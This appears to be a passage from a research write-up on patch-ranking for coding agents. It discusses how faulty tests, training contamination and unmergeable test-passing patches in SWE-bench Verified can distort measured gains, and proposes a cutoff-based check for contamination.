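The effect is probably small. Solve rates for the five ratios differ by less than 2 points with Flash, so luck might raise the score of the best of 20 versions by a point or two. An error of that size would not overturn the finding that the ranker helps, since SWE-RM's gains are 10.4 and 7.6 points, but the finer comparisons between recipes need to be checked on new tasks.

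In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. First, OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Second, models had seen tasks and their solutions in training. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so faulty tests may account for many of the remaining failures. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

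Others had similar doubts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks models' scores on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". In their analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk as high and describe the tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR (2026) had maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects review patches for 95 of its tasks, and reported that many patches that pass the tests would not be merged.

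A faulty test can mark a good patch as wrong, so a ranker that prefers that patch loses a point for a correct judgement. If all the good patches fail, the task no longer contributes to the gap. Contamination is worse because it can create a gain that does not transfer. A ranker whose base model was trained on the official fix can favour the patch that resembles it, but it can't do this on a company's private code, which the model has never seen. If maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass, a ranker trained to predict test results is not learning to predict which patches its users want.

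Developers can look for contamination by comparing the share of the gap closed on tasks from before and after the base model's training cutoff, with the same generator and number of candidates. Newer tasks may also be harder, so the comparison needs a control. This could be an untrained selector built on an older model whose cutoff predates both groups of tasks, since that model's training data can't include either set of fixes.
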